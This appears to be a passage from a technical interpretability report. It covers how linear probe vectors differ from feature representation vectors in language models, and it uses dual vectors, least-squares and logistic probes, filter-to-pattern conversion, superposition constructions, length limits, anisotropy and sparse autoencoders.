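Training a probe on data finds a compromise between these two errors. Suppose a researcher subtracts the average from the activations and from the feature values, and then fits the probe with the smallest average squared error. Least squares gives

$$b_i = \Sigma_h^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, z_i).$$

Here $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. If feature $i$ is uncorrelated with the other features and with the noise, $\mathrm{Cov}(h, z_i)$ is a multiple of $a_i$, so the trained probe points along $\Sigma_h^{-1} a_i$. The probe points along $a_i$ only in special cases, such as when the activations vary equally in all directions.

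For two uncorrelated features with unit representation vectors, the formula simplifies to

$$b_1 \propto a_1 - \frac{v}{v + \sigma^2}\cos\theta\; a_2,$$

where $v$ is now the variance of the second feature. If every text in the training data is equally happy, $v$ is zero and the trained cat probe points along $a_{\text{cat}}$. If happiness varies far more than the noise does, the probe approaches the dual direction, 37 degrees away in the running example. If the two variances are equal, the tilt is about 16 degrees. Two researchers studying the same model could find different cat probes because one collected texts with more varied moods.

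Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe the same tilt in logistic regression, a standard way of training a yes-or-no probe. They imagine a model that represents a statement's truth along one direction and another feature along a second, non-orthogonal direction. Logistic regression does not recover the truth direction, even though the other feature varies independently of truth across statements.

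Their explanation is geometric. If a flat boundary can separate the true statements from the false ones, logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Suppose the second feature stretches each group of activations into a long strip along its representation vector. The widest-margin boundary between two parallel strips runs parallel to them, so the probe, which is perpendicular to the boundary, is also perpendicular to that vector. In this simple case, logistic regression finds the dual direction.

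Marks and Tegmark also prove a version for overlapping groups. If the activations for true and false statements follow Gaussian distributions with means $\theta$ and $-\theta$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then logistic regression on unlimited data finds the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$. This has the same form as the least-squares result, except that $\Sigma$ measures variation within each group.

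They present the tilt as a weakness of logistic regression and suggest using the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean of the false ones. In their example, the second feature averages out, so this difference points along the truth direction. But to classify new statements from the same distribution, they multiply the difference by $\Sigma^{-1}$, which restores the tilt. The tilt is a fault only if the aim is to find the representation vector. In the language model LLaMA-2-13B, the mean difference and the logistic regression direction classified statements about equally well, but adding the mean difference to its activations changed the model's true-or-false answers far more.

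*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) treats the perpendicular to the separating boundary as the "truth direction", which is a probe vector in this report's terms. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes this perpendicular from the direction in which activations move when a statement changes from false to true. It points out that the two differ when a second feature with an overlapping direction shears the cloud of activations, and says they coincide if the probed feature is uncorrelated with all others. "Uncorrelated" can't refer to statistical correlation alone, because in Marks and Tegmark's example the two features are independent and the probe still tilts.

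### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem before language-model researchers did. An electroencephalogram records electrical activity at many points on the scalp, and each sensor picks up a mixture of sources. Haufe and colleagues define two vectors for each source. The activation pattern describes how strongly the source appears at each sensor, and the extraction filter contains the weights that extract the source from the recordings. A pattern corresponds to a representation vector and a filter to a probe vector.

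In the simplest example from Haufe and colleagues, one sensor records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. The patterns are $(1, 0)$ for the signal and $(1, 1)$ for the heartbeat, which are 45 degrees apart. Subtracting the second sensor from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the filter is $(1, -1)$, the dual vector. This filter weights both sensors equally in magnitude, although the brain signal never reaches the second. They warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

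They also prove a formula for converting filters into patterns. In the notation used here, it is

$$A = \Sigma_h\, B\, \Sigma_{\hat z}^{-1},$$

where $\hat z = B^\top h$ is the list of readings and $\Sigma_{\hat z}$ is their covariance matrix. The result is the set of patterns that best reconstructs the data from the readings in the least-squares sense. The formula is easy to check for exact probes without noise. In that case $\Sigma_h = A \Sigma_z A^\top$ and $A^\top B = I$, so $\Sigma_h B = A \Sigma_z$. The readings equal the true values, so multiplying by $\Sigma_{\hat z}^{-1}$ leaves $A$. With as many independent filters as dimensions, the formula reduces to $A = (B^\top)^{-1}$, which is biorthogonality again.

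For a single probe, the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_h b$, the covariance of each coordinate with the reading. Haufe and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of recordings whose means are $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so that only the first sensor carries information about the class. The covariance matrix within each class is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

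Multiplying the difference in means by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives the best linear classifier, which has weights proportional to $(1, 2)$. The uninformative sensor gets twice the weight of the informative one because its noise helps predict the informative sensor's noise. The correlation with the class label rises from 0.83 for the first sensor alone to 0.92 for the weighted sum. To convert back, we add the variance between the classes, 2.25, to the top-left entry of $\Sigma$ and multiply the resulting matrix by $(1, 2)$. This gives $(2.67, 0)$, which correctly points along the first sensor.

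The single-probe version can still mislead if features are correlated. Suppose the texts about cats in a dataset are on average 0.5 happier than the others. Even a perfect cat probe then has a pattern proportional to $a_{\text{cat}} + 0.5\,a_{\text{happy}} = (1.3, 0.4)$, which is 17 degrees away from $a_{\text{cat}}$. The difference in means has the same error. Applying the full formula to both probes together removes this error, but only for the features included. A related approach, which *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls an encoding probe, predicts activations directly from the properties of the text, without filters.

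### Probes and patterns in neural networks

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports the same problem with concept activation vectors, which are directions researchers get by training linear classifiers to detect a concept in a network's activations. The classifiers detect the concept well, but their weights estimate its direction poorly, so the paper replaces the weights with patterns.

In language models, a probe's weights and its pattern can point in very different directions. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes on activation vectors recorded while LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reasoned step by step. Each probe predicted whether copying an activation vector into a run without written reasoning would produce the right answer. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was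 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen, so the two were typically more than 70 degrees apart.

The patterns had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference in class means. Close agreement is expected, because Haufe and colleagues show that a least-squares probe's pattern equals the covariance between the data and the label, which for a yes-or-no label is proportional to the difference in means. Mehrafarin and Konstas used logistic regression, for which the agreement is only approximate. The high cosine therefore confirms that the conversion works as expected, but not that the model uses either vector.

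*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies how LLaMA 3.1 8B represents the priority of different instructions and compares three probes: the difference in means, that difference multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix, and logistic regression. All three separate the classes cleanly, but only the difference-in-means reading is partly aligned with the main remaining direction of variation in the activations. This is what one would expect if the other two methods correct for overlapping features, although the comparison uses a different layer for each method.

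Angles between trained probes are therefore weak evidence about angles between representation vectors. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes for six properties in five models and found that the absolute cosine between any two probes in the same model was at most 0.25. The paper takes this as confirmation that the properties are structurally independent. But it also computed the differences in mean activations for the same properties, and a single direction accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance in those differences.

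Biorthogonality shows how both results could hold. If six representation vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 92% of their total squared length lies along one direction, but their dual vectors have pairwise cosines of only −0.2. With a hundred such vectors, the duals have cosines of −0.01 and would pass almost any test of near-orthogonality. However, the overlap in the differences in means may have another cause. The paper attributes it to a shared signal that the prompt has been modified, which would appear in every difference in means even if the six representation vectors were orthogonal.

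## How strongly can features overlap and still be read?

With dual vectors as probes, a layer can read up to $d$ features exactly, even if their representation vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.9. No exact probes exist for more than $d$ features, but superposition still doesn't require representation vectors that are close to orthogonal. Proposition 9 of Garg and colleagues shows that a layer can store far more features than it has dimensions, with every pair of representation vectors pointing in almost the same direction, and a linear probe can still read each feature. Every pair of probe vectors can also point in almost the same direction, and each probe can be almost orthogonal to its own feature's representation vector.

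### Adding a shared vector to every feature

The construction starts from $m + 2$ vectors of length 1, written $c_1, \dots, c_m$, $a^*$ and $b^*$. Any two of them have an inner product below $\mu$ in absolute value, and the random-sign argument guarantees that such a set exists. Feature $i$ then gets the two vectors

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*.$$

Every representation vector contains the same multiple of $a^*$, and every probe vector contains the same multiple of $b^*$. The number $\lambda$ sets how large these shared parts are.

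The simplest case has two features in four dimensions, with the four coordinate axes as $c_1$, $c_2$, $a^*$ and $b^*$. Setting $\lambda = 3$ gives

$$a_1 = (1, 0, 3, 0), \quad a_2 = (0, 1, 3, 0), \quad b_1 = (1, 0, 0, 3), \quad b_2 = (0, 1, 0, 3).$$

All four vectors have a squared length of 10. The inner product $a_1 \cdot a_2$ is 9, so the representation vectors have a cosine of 0.9 and are 26 degrees apart. The same is true of the probes. Each feature's representation vector and probe have an inner product of 1 and a cosine of 0.1, so they are 84 degrees apart. The interference is zero, because $b_1 \cdot a_2$ and $b_2 \cdot a_1$ are both 0.

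Suppose the first feature is "about cats" and the second is "happy". A text with values 1 and 0.5 has the activation vector $h = (1, 0.5, 4.5, 0)$, and the probes correctly read 1 and 0.5. The shared third coordinate accounts for 94% of the squared length of $h$, but it doesn't affect either reading because both probes are zero there. If we instead used each feature's representation vector as its probe, scaled to give 1 on that vector, the readings would be 1.45 and 1.4.

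### Following the inner products

With more features than dimensions, the $c_i$ can't all be exactly orthogonal, so small errors appear. Multiplying out one probe and one representation vector gives

$$b_i \cdot a_j = c_i \cdot c_j + \lambda\,(c_i \cdot a^*) + \lambda\,(b^* \cdot c_j) + \lambda^2\,(b^* \cdot a^*).$$

For different features, all four inner products on the right are below $\mu$ in absolute value, so the interference is below $(1 + \lambda)^2\mu$. For a feature's own vectors, the first term is exactly 1 and the others add an error of at most $(2\lambda + \lambda^2)\mu$. With at most $k$ features active and values between −1 and 1, the total error in any reading is below $k(1+\lambda)^2\mu$. Choosing

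$$\mu = \frac{\varepsilon}{k(1+\lambda)^2}$$

therefore keeps every reading within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. (The paper prints $k(1+\lambda^2)$ in the denominator, apparently a slip, since its later bound on the number of dimensions matches the version here.)

The inner product of two representation vectors has a different last term:

$$a_i \cdot a_j = c_i \cdot c_j + \lambda\,(c_i \cdot a^*) + \lambda\,(a^* \cdot c_j) + \lambda^2.$$

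The last term now contains the inner product of $a^*$ with itself, which is 1, so the term equals $\lambda^2$. The squared length of each vector is close to $1 + \lambda^2$, so the cosine between two representation vectors is about $\lambda^2/(1+\lambda^2)$. The same calculation with $b^*$ gives the same cosine between two probes. The cosine between a feature's representation vector and its probe is about $1/(1+\lambda^2)$. Garg and colleagues choose a value $\delta$ for this cosine and set $\lambda = \sqrt{1/\delta - 1}$. The four-dimensional example corresponds to $\delta = 0.1$.

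The construction works because the shared parts $a^*$ and $b^*$ each appear on only one side of the reading $b_i \cdot a_j$. Neither is ever multiplied by itself, and the vectors each one is multiplied by are nearly orthogonal to it.

The encoder and decoder vectors of an SAE feature can be almost orthogonal and still give accurate readings, so a low cosine between them doesn't by itself show that something is wrong with the SAE.

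### The price in dimensions

The smaller $\mu$ is, the more dimensions the near-orthogonal vectors need. Substituting the value above into the random-sign count gives

$$d \approx \frac{4k^2(1+\lambda)^4}{\varepsilon^2}\ln m.$$

Garg and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as fixed, so the number of dimensions is still of order $k^2 \log m$, the same as without any overlap. But the factor $(1+\lambda)^4$ is 256 when $\lambda = 3$. With a million features, twenty active at once and a tolerance of 0.5, this raises the number of dimensions from about 88,000 to about 23 million, which is more than enough to give each feature its own axis.

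This growth comes from drawing $a^*$ and $b^*$ at random along with the other vectors. Two random directions overlap slightly, and the formula for $b_i \cdot a_j$ multiplies that overlap by $\lambda^2$. This adds the same error to every interference term, so the errors add up across the active features.

Reserving two dimensions for the shared parts removes the problem. Take any near-orthogonal vectors $c_i$ that can serve as their own probes, and append two coordinates:

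$$a_i = (c_i, \lambda, 0), \qquad b_i = (c_i, 0, \lambda).$$

The appended coordinates contribute $0 \cdot \lambda + \lambda \cdot 0 = 0$ to the dot product of any probe and any representation vector, so $b_i \cdot a_j = c_i \cdot c_j$. Every reading on every input is therefore the same as with the $c_i$ alone, and adding the overlap takes two extra dimensions, whatever $\lambda$ is.

| $\lambda$ | Cosine between two features' representation vectors | Cosine between a feature's own two vectors | Dimensions with random $a^*$ and $b^*$ | Dimensions with two reserved |
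|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 88,000 | 88,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 million | 88,000 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 23 million | 88,000 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.3 billion | 88,000 |

The table lists rounded dimensions for the same million features, so the two extra dimensions don't show. The quadratics modulo 101, which needed only 10,201 dimensions, do better than random vectors here too. Adding two coordinates with $\lambda = 3$ brings their total to 10,203 dimensions without changing the error, even though every pair of representation vectors now has a cosine of at least 0.9.

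If only the representation vectors need to overlap, one extra dimension is enough, because the plain probe $(c_i, 0)$ reads $(c_i, \lambda)$ just as well. The shared part of the probes is there only to show that probes can overlap too. It picks up nothing from the features, and it makes the probes longer and so more sensitive to noise. (The representation vectors also have to be longer than the $c_i$, so a limit on vector lengths would limit the overlap.)

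### Subtracting the mean

Proposition 9 is an existence proof. Garg and colleagues pick the vectors by hand and don't train or examine a model, so the result gives no reason to expect that language models arrange their features this way.

The overlap is also of a very simple kind. Averaging the representation vectors gives $\bar a = \bar c + \lambda a^*$, where $\bar c$ is the average of the $c_i$. Subtracting this mean from each representation vector leaves $c_i - \bar c$, and the shared part is gone. For a hundred features with exactly orthogonal $c_i$ and $\lambda = 3$, the subtraction changes every pairwise cosine from 0.9 to about −0.01. (The four-dimensional example is too small to show this, because subtracting the mean of two vectors always leaves two opposite ones.)

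The features in Proposition 9 can therefore be described as orthogonal once the angles are measured from the mean, but features can also be readable when they have overlap that subtracting a mean doesn't remove. Suppose the features fall into a hundred equally large topics, and each topic $g$ has a reserved axis $t_g$. Let feature $i$ in topic $g$ have the representation vector $c_i + 3t_g$ and the probe $c_i$. The interference is again exactly $c_i \cdot c_j$. Two features from the same topic have a cosine of about 0.9, and two from different topics have a cosine near 0. The overall mean contains only a hundredth of each topic's offset, so subtracting it leaves the same-topic cosines at about 0.9. The topic axes use a hundred dimensions. Like Proposition 9, this is a construction rather than a finding about trained models, although features that a model learns from correlated data might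 well overlap in groups.

### Shared directions in real models

Activation vectors in language models can have a large part in common. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that the vectors in three early models were strongly anisotropic, meaning that their directions were not spread evenly. In GPT-2, the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in different contexts was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, so the vectors lay in a narrow cone. Ethayarajh concluded that a raw cosine means little without this baseline. If random pairs average 0.99, two occurrences of one word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than the average random pair.

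Newer models show the same pattern. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that the average cosine between random activation vectors ranges from 0.86 to 0.99 across six representative models, and is 0.99 for both Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B.

These are cosines between activation vectors, each of which is a sum over many features, whereas Proposition 9 is about the representation vectors of single features. The construction would also produce a narrow cone. If $\lambda = 3$ and the $c_i$ are orthogonal, two texts that each have twenty active features with a value of 1, but share none of them, would have activation vectors with a cosine of 180/181, or about 0.994.

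However, a narrow cone doesn't show that representation vectors overlap. If every text had exactly twenty active features with a value of 1, each activation vector would be the sum of twenty of the $c_i$ plus $60a^*$. A layer that had the orthogonal $c_i$ as its representation vectors and added the constant vector $60a^*$ to every input would produce exactly the same activations, so we can't use the cosines between activations to distinguish the two layers.

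A single shared offset doesn't always describe the activations well, either. Holmström and colleagues also counted how many principal components (orthogonal directions, ranked by how much the activations vary along them) account for 98% of the variance at one layer of each model. The count was 3,477 for OPT-6.7B and only two for Qwen3-8B, although the average cosine was 0.99 in both. Principal components normally describe variation around the mean, so a constant offset doesn't affect them. The OPT-6.7B result fits a broad cloud of points shifted away from the origin. In Qwen3-8B, a few directions dominate even after one subtracts the mean. Information about a text's language lies largely outside the top components, so the directions that dominate the cosines can differ from those that carry a readable feature.

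The overlap between the input vectors that a model stores for its tokens varies even more from model to model. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) measured the average pairwise cosine between these vectors within each of six models and found values from 0.01 for DeepSeek-V3-Base to 0.45 for the much smaller SmolLM2-135M.

The output vectors, which act as probes on the final activation vector, offer the closest parallel to the shared part $\lambda b^*$. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, point out that subtracting the mean output vector from every output vector leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The subtraction changes every token's score by the same amount, and the predicted probabilities depend only on differences between scores. The mean output vector may therefore have a large inner product with the activations without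 affecting predictions, whereas $b^*$ in Proposition 9 has almost no inner product with any representation vector. The mean also cancels in a difference such as "king" minus "queen", so it doesn't affect the angles between the concept directions that Jiang and colleagues study.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) traces this shift to Adam, the optimiser most developers use to train language models. At each training step, the gradients for all the output vectors sum to zero, so plain gradient descent would leave the vectors' mean unchanged. Adam rescales each token's update according to the size of its past gradients, which depends on how common the token is. The rescaled updates no longer cancel, so the whole set of vectors drifts away from the origin.

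To test this, they trained small models in nine combinations of model and dataset size, once with standard Adam and once with a version that rescales all token vectors equally. With standard Adam, the length of the mean token vector was 0.63 to 0.82 times the average length of a token vector. With the modified version, this ratio was at most 0.03. (In the construction with $\lambda = 3$ and many features, it would be about 0.95.) The change barely affected how well the models predicted text, with test losses differing by at most 0.06. But the cosines between token vectors were a poor guide to meaning in the standard models. Their correlation with human ratings of word similarity was at most 0.16, compared with at least 0.55 in the modified models.

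Adam may not be the only cause of anisotropy, particularly in activation vectors. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) review explanations based on rare tokens, the use of the same vectors for input and output, and the attention mechanism. They also propose that training preferentially amplifies a few directions along which the activations already vary. None of these explanations requires features to share an offset as Proposition 9 does, so anisotropy isn't evidence that trained models use that construction.

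## What do limits on vector length rule out?

The overlapping features in Proposition 9 have long vectors. With $\lambda = 3$, every representation vector and every probe has a length of about 3.2, compared with 1 when there is no overlap. In Proposition 11 of Garg and colleagues, no representation vector or probe is longer than some limit $\gamma$, and every reading is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. Under these conditions, each feature's representation vector and probe must point in similar directions, and the vectors of different features can't be too close to parallel. If $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, these requirements reduce to ordinary orthogonality.

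### Why the product of the lengths matters

Let $\varphi_i$ be the angle between feature $i$'s representation vector and its probe. By the definition of the cosine,

$$\cos\varphi_i = \frac{b_i \cdot a_i}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_i\|}.$$

An accurate probe has a dot product of about 1 with its own feature's representation vector, so the cosine of the angle between them is about 1 divided by the product of their lengths. If that product is 1, the two vectors have about the same direction. If it is 10, as in the construction with $\lambda = 3$, they are about 84 degrees apart.

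Limiting the length of only the representation vectors, or only the probes, rules out nothing. Dividing every representation vector by 3.2 and multiplying every probe by 3.2 doesn't change the angles or the inner products $b_i \cdot a_j$, so the readings stay the same. In the construction with $\lambda = 3$, this rescaling gives representation vectors of length 1 and probes of length 10.

A single length also depends on the units of the feature. If a researcher scores cat content from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the representation vector becomes 100 times shorter and the probe 100 times longer, but their product stays the same. (The product does depend on the choice of coordinates for the activation space.)

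### The limit for exact readings

The argument is simplest when readings are exact. The probe $b_i$ is then at right angles to every other feature's representation vector $a_j$. The part of $a_i$ that points along $b_i$ contributes nothing to $a_i \cdot a_j$, and the rest of $a_i$ is a fraction $\sin\varphi_i$ of its length. The cosine between $a_i$ and $a_j$ is therefore at most $\sin\varphi_i$ in absolute value. If neither vector of feature $i$ is longer than $\gamma$, then $\cos\varphi_i$ is at least $1/\gamma^2$, so

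$$|\cos\theta_{ij}| \le \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{\gamma^4}}.$$

Exchanging the roles of $a$ and $b$ gives the same limit for two probes.

| Length limit $\gamma$ | Smallest cosine between a feature's own two vectors | Largest cosine between two features | Smallest angle between them | Largest cosine if many features all overlap equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90° | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 56° | 0.32 |
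| 1.2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 44° | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 26° | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 14° | 0.94 |

The limit loosens very quickly as $\gamma$ rises above 1. Lengths 10% above 1 allow a cosine of 0.56, and forcing every cosine below 0.1 requires a $\gamma$ of no more than about 1.0025.

Two features in a plane can reach the largest cosine in every row. Two representation vectors of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ have dual vectors of length $1/\sin\theta$, which serve as the probes. Multiplying the representation vectors by $\gamma$ and dividing the probes by $\gamma$ keeps the readings exact. All four vectors have length $\gamma$ when $\sin\theta = 1/\gamma^2$, and the cosine between the two features is then $\sqrt{1 - 1/\gamma^4}$.

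The cat and happiness vectors, with their cosine of 0.6, are an example with $\gamma^2 = 1.25$. After rescaling, they are

$$a_{\text{cat}} = (1.12, 0), \quad a_{\text{happy}} = (0.67, 0.89), \quad b_{\text{cat}} = (0.89, -0.67), \quad b_{\text{happy}} = (0, 1.12).$$

All four have length 1.12, so a limit of 1.1 would rule this pair out.

The last column of the table is lower because a probe has to cancel more when many features overlap. If there are many representation vectors of length 1 and every pair has the same positive cosine $\rho$, each dual vector has length about $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The product of the lengths is then at most $\gamma^2$ only if $\rho$ is at most about $1 - 1/\gamma^4$.

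With plain probes, which read $(c_i, \lambda)$ with $(c_i, 0)$, Proposition 9's construction reaches this value even in superposition. A layer could therefore hold far more features than dimensions, with a cosine of about 0.5 between every pair, using lengths of only 1.2.

### The limit with a tolerance

Proposition 11 allows for errors in the readings. If feature $i$ alone is active at full strength, its reading is $b_i \cdot a_i$, which must exceed $1 - \varepsilon$. If feature $j$ alone is active, the reading of feature $i$ is $b_i \cdot a_j$, which must be smaller than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. The first condition gives

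$$\cos\varphi_i > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\gamma^2},$$

which is the part of the proposition about a feature's own two vectors.

For two different features, we first need to show that $b_i$ and $a_j$ are nearly at right angles. A small inner product isn't enough, because two short vectors can have a small inner product and still point the same way. However, the four lengths satisfy

$$\big(\|b_i\|\|a_j\|\big)\big(\|b_j\|\|a_i\|\big) = \big(\|b_i\|\|a_i\|\big)\big(\|b_j\|\|a_j\|\big) > (1-\varepsilon)^2.$$

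At least one bracket on the left must therefore exceed $1-\varepsilon$. We can label the features so that this bracket is $\|b_i\|\|a_j\|$. The cosine between $b_i$ and $a_j$ is then below $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ in absolute value.

Now scale $a_i$ and $a_j$ to length 1 and split each into a part along $b_i$ and a remainder at right angles to it. Their inner product is the sum of what the two parallel parts contribute and what the two remainders contribute. The parallel parts contribute less than $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. The remainders contribute at most the length of $a_i$'s remainder, which is $\sin\varphi_i$. Together,

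$$|\cos\theta_{ij}| < \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} + \sqrt{1 - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\gamma^4}}.$$

The same steps with $a$ and $b$ exchanged prove the limit for probes.

The preprint by Garg and colleagues has $\varepsilon\gamma^2/(1-\varepsilon)$ as the first term. Their proof separately bounds each length below by $(1-\varepsilon)/\gamma$, which should put $(1-\varepsilon)^2$ in the denominator rather than $1-\varepsilon$. The printed bound is still true, because choosing the better of the two probes, as above, gives a first term no larger than theirs.

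### How quickly orthogonality returns

With $\gamma = 1$, the bound is close to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ for small $\varepsilon$, so reducing the tolerance $\varepsilon$ a hundredfold lowers the largest allowed cosine only about tenfold. If only one feature is active at a time, a tolerance of 0.1 allows two features to be as close as about 58 degrees. For example, the representation vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$ can have length 1 and be separated by that angle, with a probe $b_1$, also of length 1, 26 degrees from $a_1$ on the side away from $a_2$ and therefore 84 degrees from $a_2$. The probe's output is 0.9 for its own feature and 0.1 for the other, so both errors are 0.1. The smallest angle is 81 degrees with a tolerance of 0.01 and 87 degrees with 0.001.

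Most of this freedom comes from letting each probe give less than 1 on its own feature. If it had to give exactly 1, a length limit of 1 would force $b_i = a_i$. The cosine between two features would then equal their interference, so a tolerance of 0.1 would keep them at least 84 degrees apart.

If both features can be active at once, the two errors can add up to 0.2, which is too much. Making $b_1$ orthogonal to $a_2$ removes the interference, and the features can then be as little as about 64 degrees apart. With the tolerance of 0.5 from earlier examples, the same arrangement allows them to be as little as 30 degrees apart.

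The bound can also fail to rule out anything. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma^2 = 2$, it is slightly above 1 (1.12 in the printed version), and no cosine can exceed 1. The bound is this loose partly because the last step of the proof replaces some factors below 1 with 1. Keeping those factors would exclude angles below about 20 degrees.

### An assumption that doesn't mention probes

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, limit overlap in a different way. They assume that every representation vector has length 1 and that, for some constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1,

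$$\Big\|\sum_i v_i a_i\Big\| \ge \kappa\,\|v\|$$

for every list of weights $v$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. (They write the constant as $\gamma$, but it isn't a length limit.) If two $k$-sparse lists of feature values produced the same activation vector, their difference would break this condition, so some decoder can always recover the values.

If one feature has a weight of 1 and another has a weight of −1, their weighted sum is $a_i - a_j$, which has squared length $2 - 2\cos\theta_{ij}$. The condition requires this squared length to be at least $2\kappa^2$, so the cosine of the angle between the features is at most $1 - \kappa^2$, which is 0.75 for $\kappa = 0.5$. Peng and colleagues don't give $\kappa$ a value, so their theory doesn't require features to be nearly orthogonal.

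This doesn't contradict the point about limiting one side, because the condition restricts combinations of representation vectors as well as their lengths. Under this condition, every representation vector must be at least $\kappa$ away from the span of any $2k-1$ others, so a probe no longer than $1/\kappa$ can read it exactly while ignoring those others. But the condition doesn't guarantee a short probe that reads one feature while ignoring all $m-1$ others.

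### What could limit lengths in a real model?

Language models have no fixed limit $\gamma$ on the lengths of feature vectors, but several parts of their design and training could have a similar effect. Most of these act on only one of the two lengths.

Normalisation layers rescale the activation vector to a roughly fixed length before the next part of the model uses it. This limits the representation side as a whole, not each feature separately. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) points out that how much a feature is rescaled depends on everything else in the activation vector. In the construction with $\lambda = 3$, twenty active features with orthogonal $c_i$ give an activation vector of length 60, compared with 4.5 without the shared part. After normalisation, the part of the vector that distinguishes one feature from another is about 13 times weaker than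 it would be without overlap. A probe could compensate by being 13 times longer, and normalisation does not prevent this.

Weight decay shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. If one set of weights writes a feature along $a_i$ and another reads it along $b_i$, weight decay penalises $\|a_i\|^2 + \|b_i\|^2$, which is at least twice the product of the two lengths. For two features at an angle $\theta$ with exact readings, the smallest possible penalty per feature is $2/\sin\theta$, which is 2 for orthogonal features, 2.5 for a cosine of 0.6, and 4.6 for a cosine of 0.9.

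This penalises overlap but doesn't forbid it, and training can still produce overlap if it helps predictions. The effect is also less direct in a real model, where many weights may contribute to one feature. If a normalisation layer comes between writing and reading a feature, it undoes any uniform shrinkage of the representation vectors. Weight decay then mainly limits the length of the probes, while normalisation limits the length of the representation vectors.

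Researchers sometimes penalise the length of their own probes. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains logistic probes with a ridge penalty, which penalises squared length, and then adds the probe vectors to activations to steer the model. Because the model is frozen, its representation vectors have fixed lengths, so limiting the probe's length does limit the product of the two lengths. In the least-squares version, a very strong penalty turns the probe towards $\mathrm{Cov}(h, z_i)$, which points along $a_i$ if the feature is uncorrelated with everything else. However, penalising the probe doesn't limit how the model arranges its features.

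Noise of a fixed size makes long probes inaccurate, but a model can avoid this by making all its representation vectors longer and its probes shorter. This rescaling doesn't reduce errors that grow in proportion to the activations, such as interference from other features, because those errors depend on the product of vector length and probe length.

In the running example with a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions and twenty active features, this interference has a standard deviation of 0.07 for a probe of length 1. Suppose the directions for "Christmas" and "December" overlap, with an angle $\theta$ between them, and the "Christmas" probe cancels "December" exactly. The probe then has length $1/\sin\theta$, which raises the standard deviation to $0.07/\sin\theta$. Keeping it below 0.1 requires an angle of at least 44 degrees. This limits how much the two directions can overlap,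 but the minimum angle is still far below the 90 degrees that orthogonality requires.

Finite precision also causes errors that grow with the activations, but they are far smaller. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) studies 2,304-dimensional activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B in the bfloat16 number format, which keeps eight significant binary digits. One rounding therefore typically moves the activation vector by about 0.15% of its length. With twenty active features, the least favourable case is that their representation vectors are almost parallel. Even then, if the rounding errors are spread evenly over the coordinates, the product of the lengths would have to reach about 150 before the errors in a reading had a standard deviation of 0.1. At that product, two features can be as little as 0.4 degrees apart.

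### Lengths in sparse autoencoders

SAEs let researchers check both vectors of a feature, at least as the SAE has learned them. Most SAEs fix the length of only one. Brzozowski and Chung explain that scaling the encoder down and the decoder up by the same factor leaves the reconstruction unchanged but can make the usual penalty on feature values arbitrarily small. The standard remedy is to set every decoder vector to length 1 during training, which doesn't limit the length of the encoder vectors.

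*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses the same freedom after training to normalise the decoder vectors again, and rescales the encoder so that the SAE's output doesn't change.

Proposition 11 is about linear readings, so it doesn't apply directly to the SAE in *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026). That SAE scores a feature by the cosine between the encoder vector and the activation vector, with a learned adjustment for the activation vector's length. Its encoder and decoder vectors all have length 1, so if the encoder gave accurate linear readings, the proposition would force the features to be nearly orthogonal.

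Nobody appears to have published measurements of the product $\|a_i\|\|b_i\|$, either for SAE features or for a model's own features. Researchers have separately measured the inner product $b_i \cdot a_i$ and the cosine $\cos\varphi_i$, and dividing the first by the second gives this product.

Brzozowski and Chung measured the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors in SAEs for three language models, and found two groups of values, one near 1 and one near 0. They conjecture that the features in the low group are artefacts of training. An inner product near 0 means that the encoder barely responds to the feature's own decoder vector. The inner product is a better test than the cosine because even a readable feature's two vectors can have a cosine near 0.

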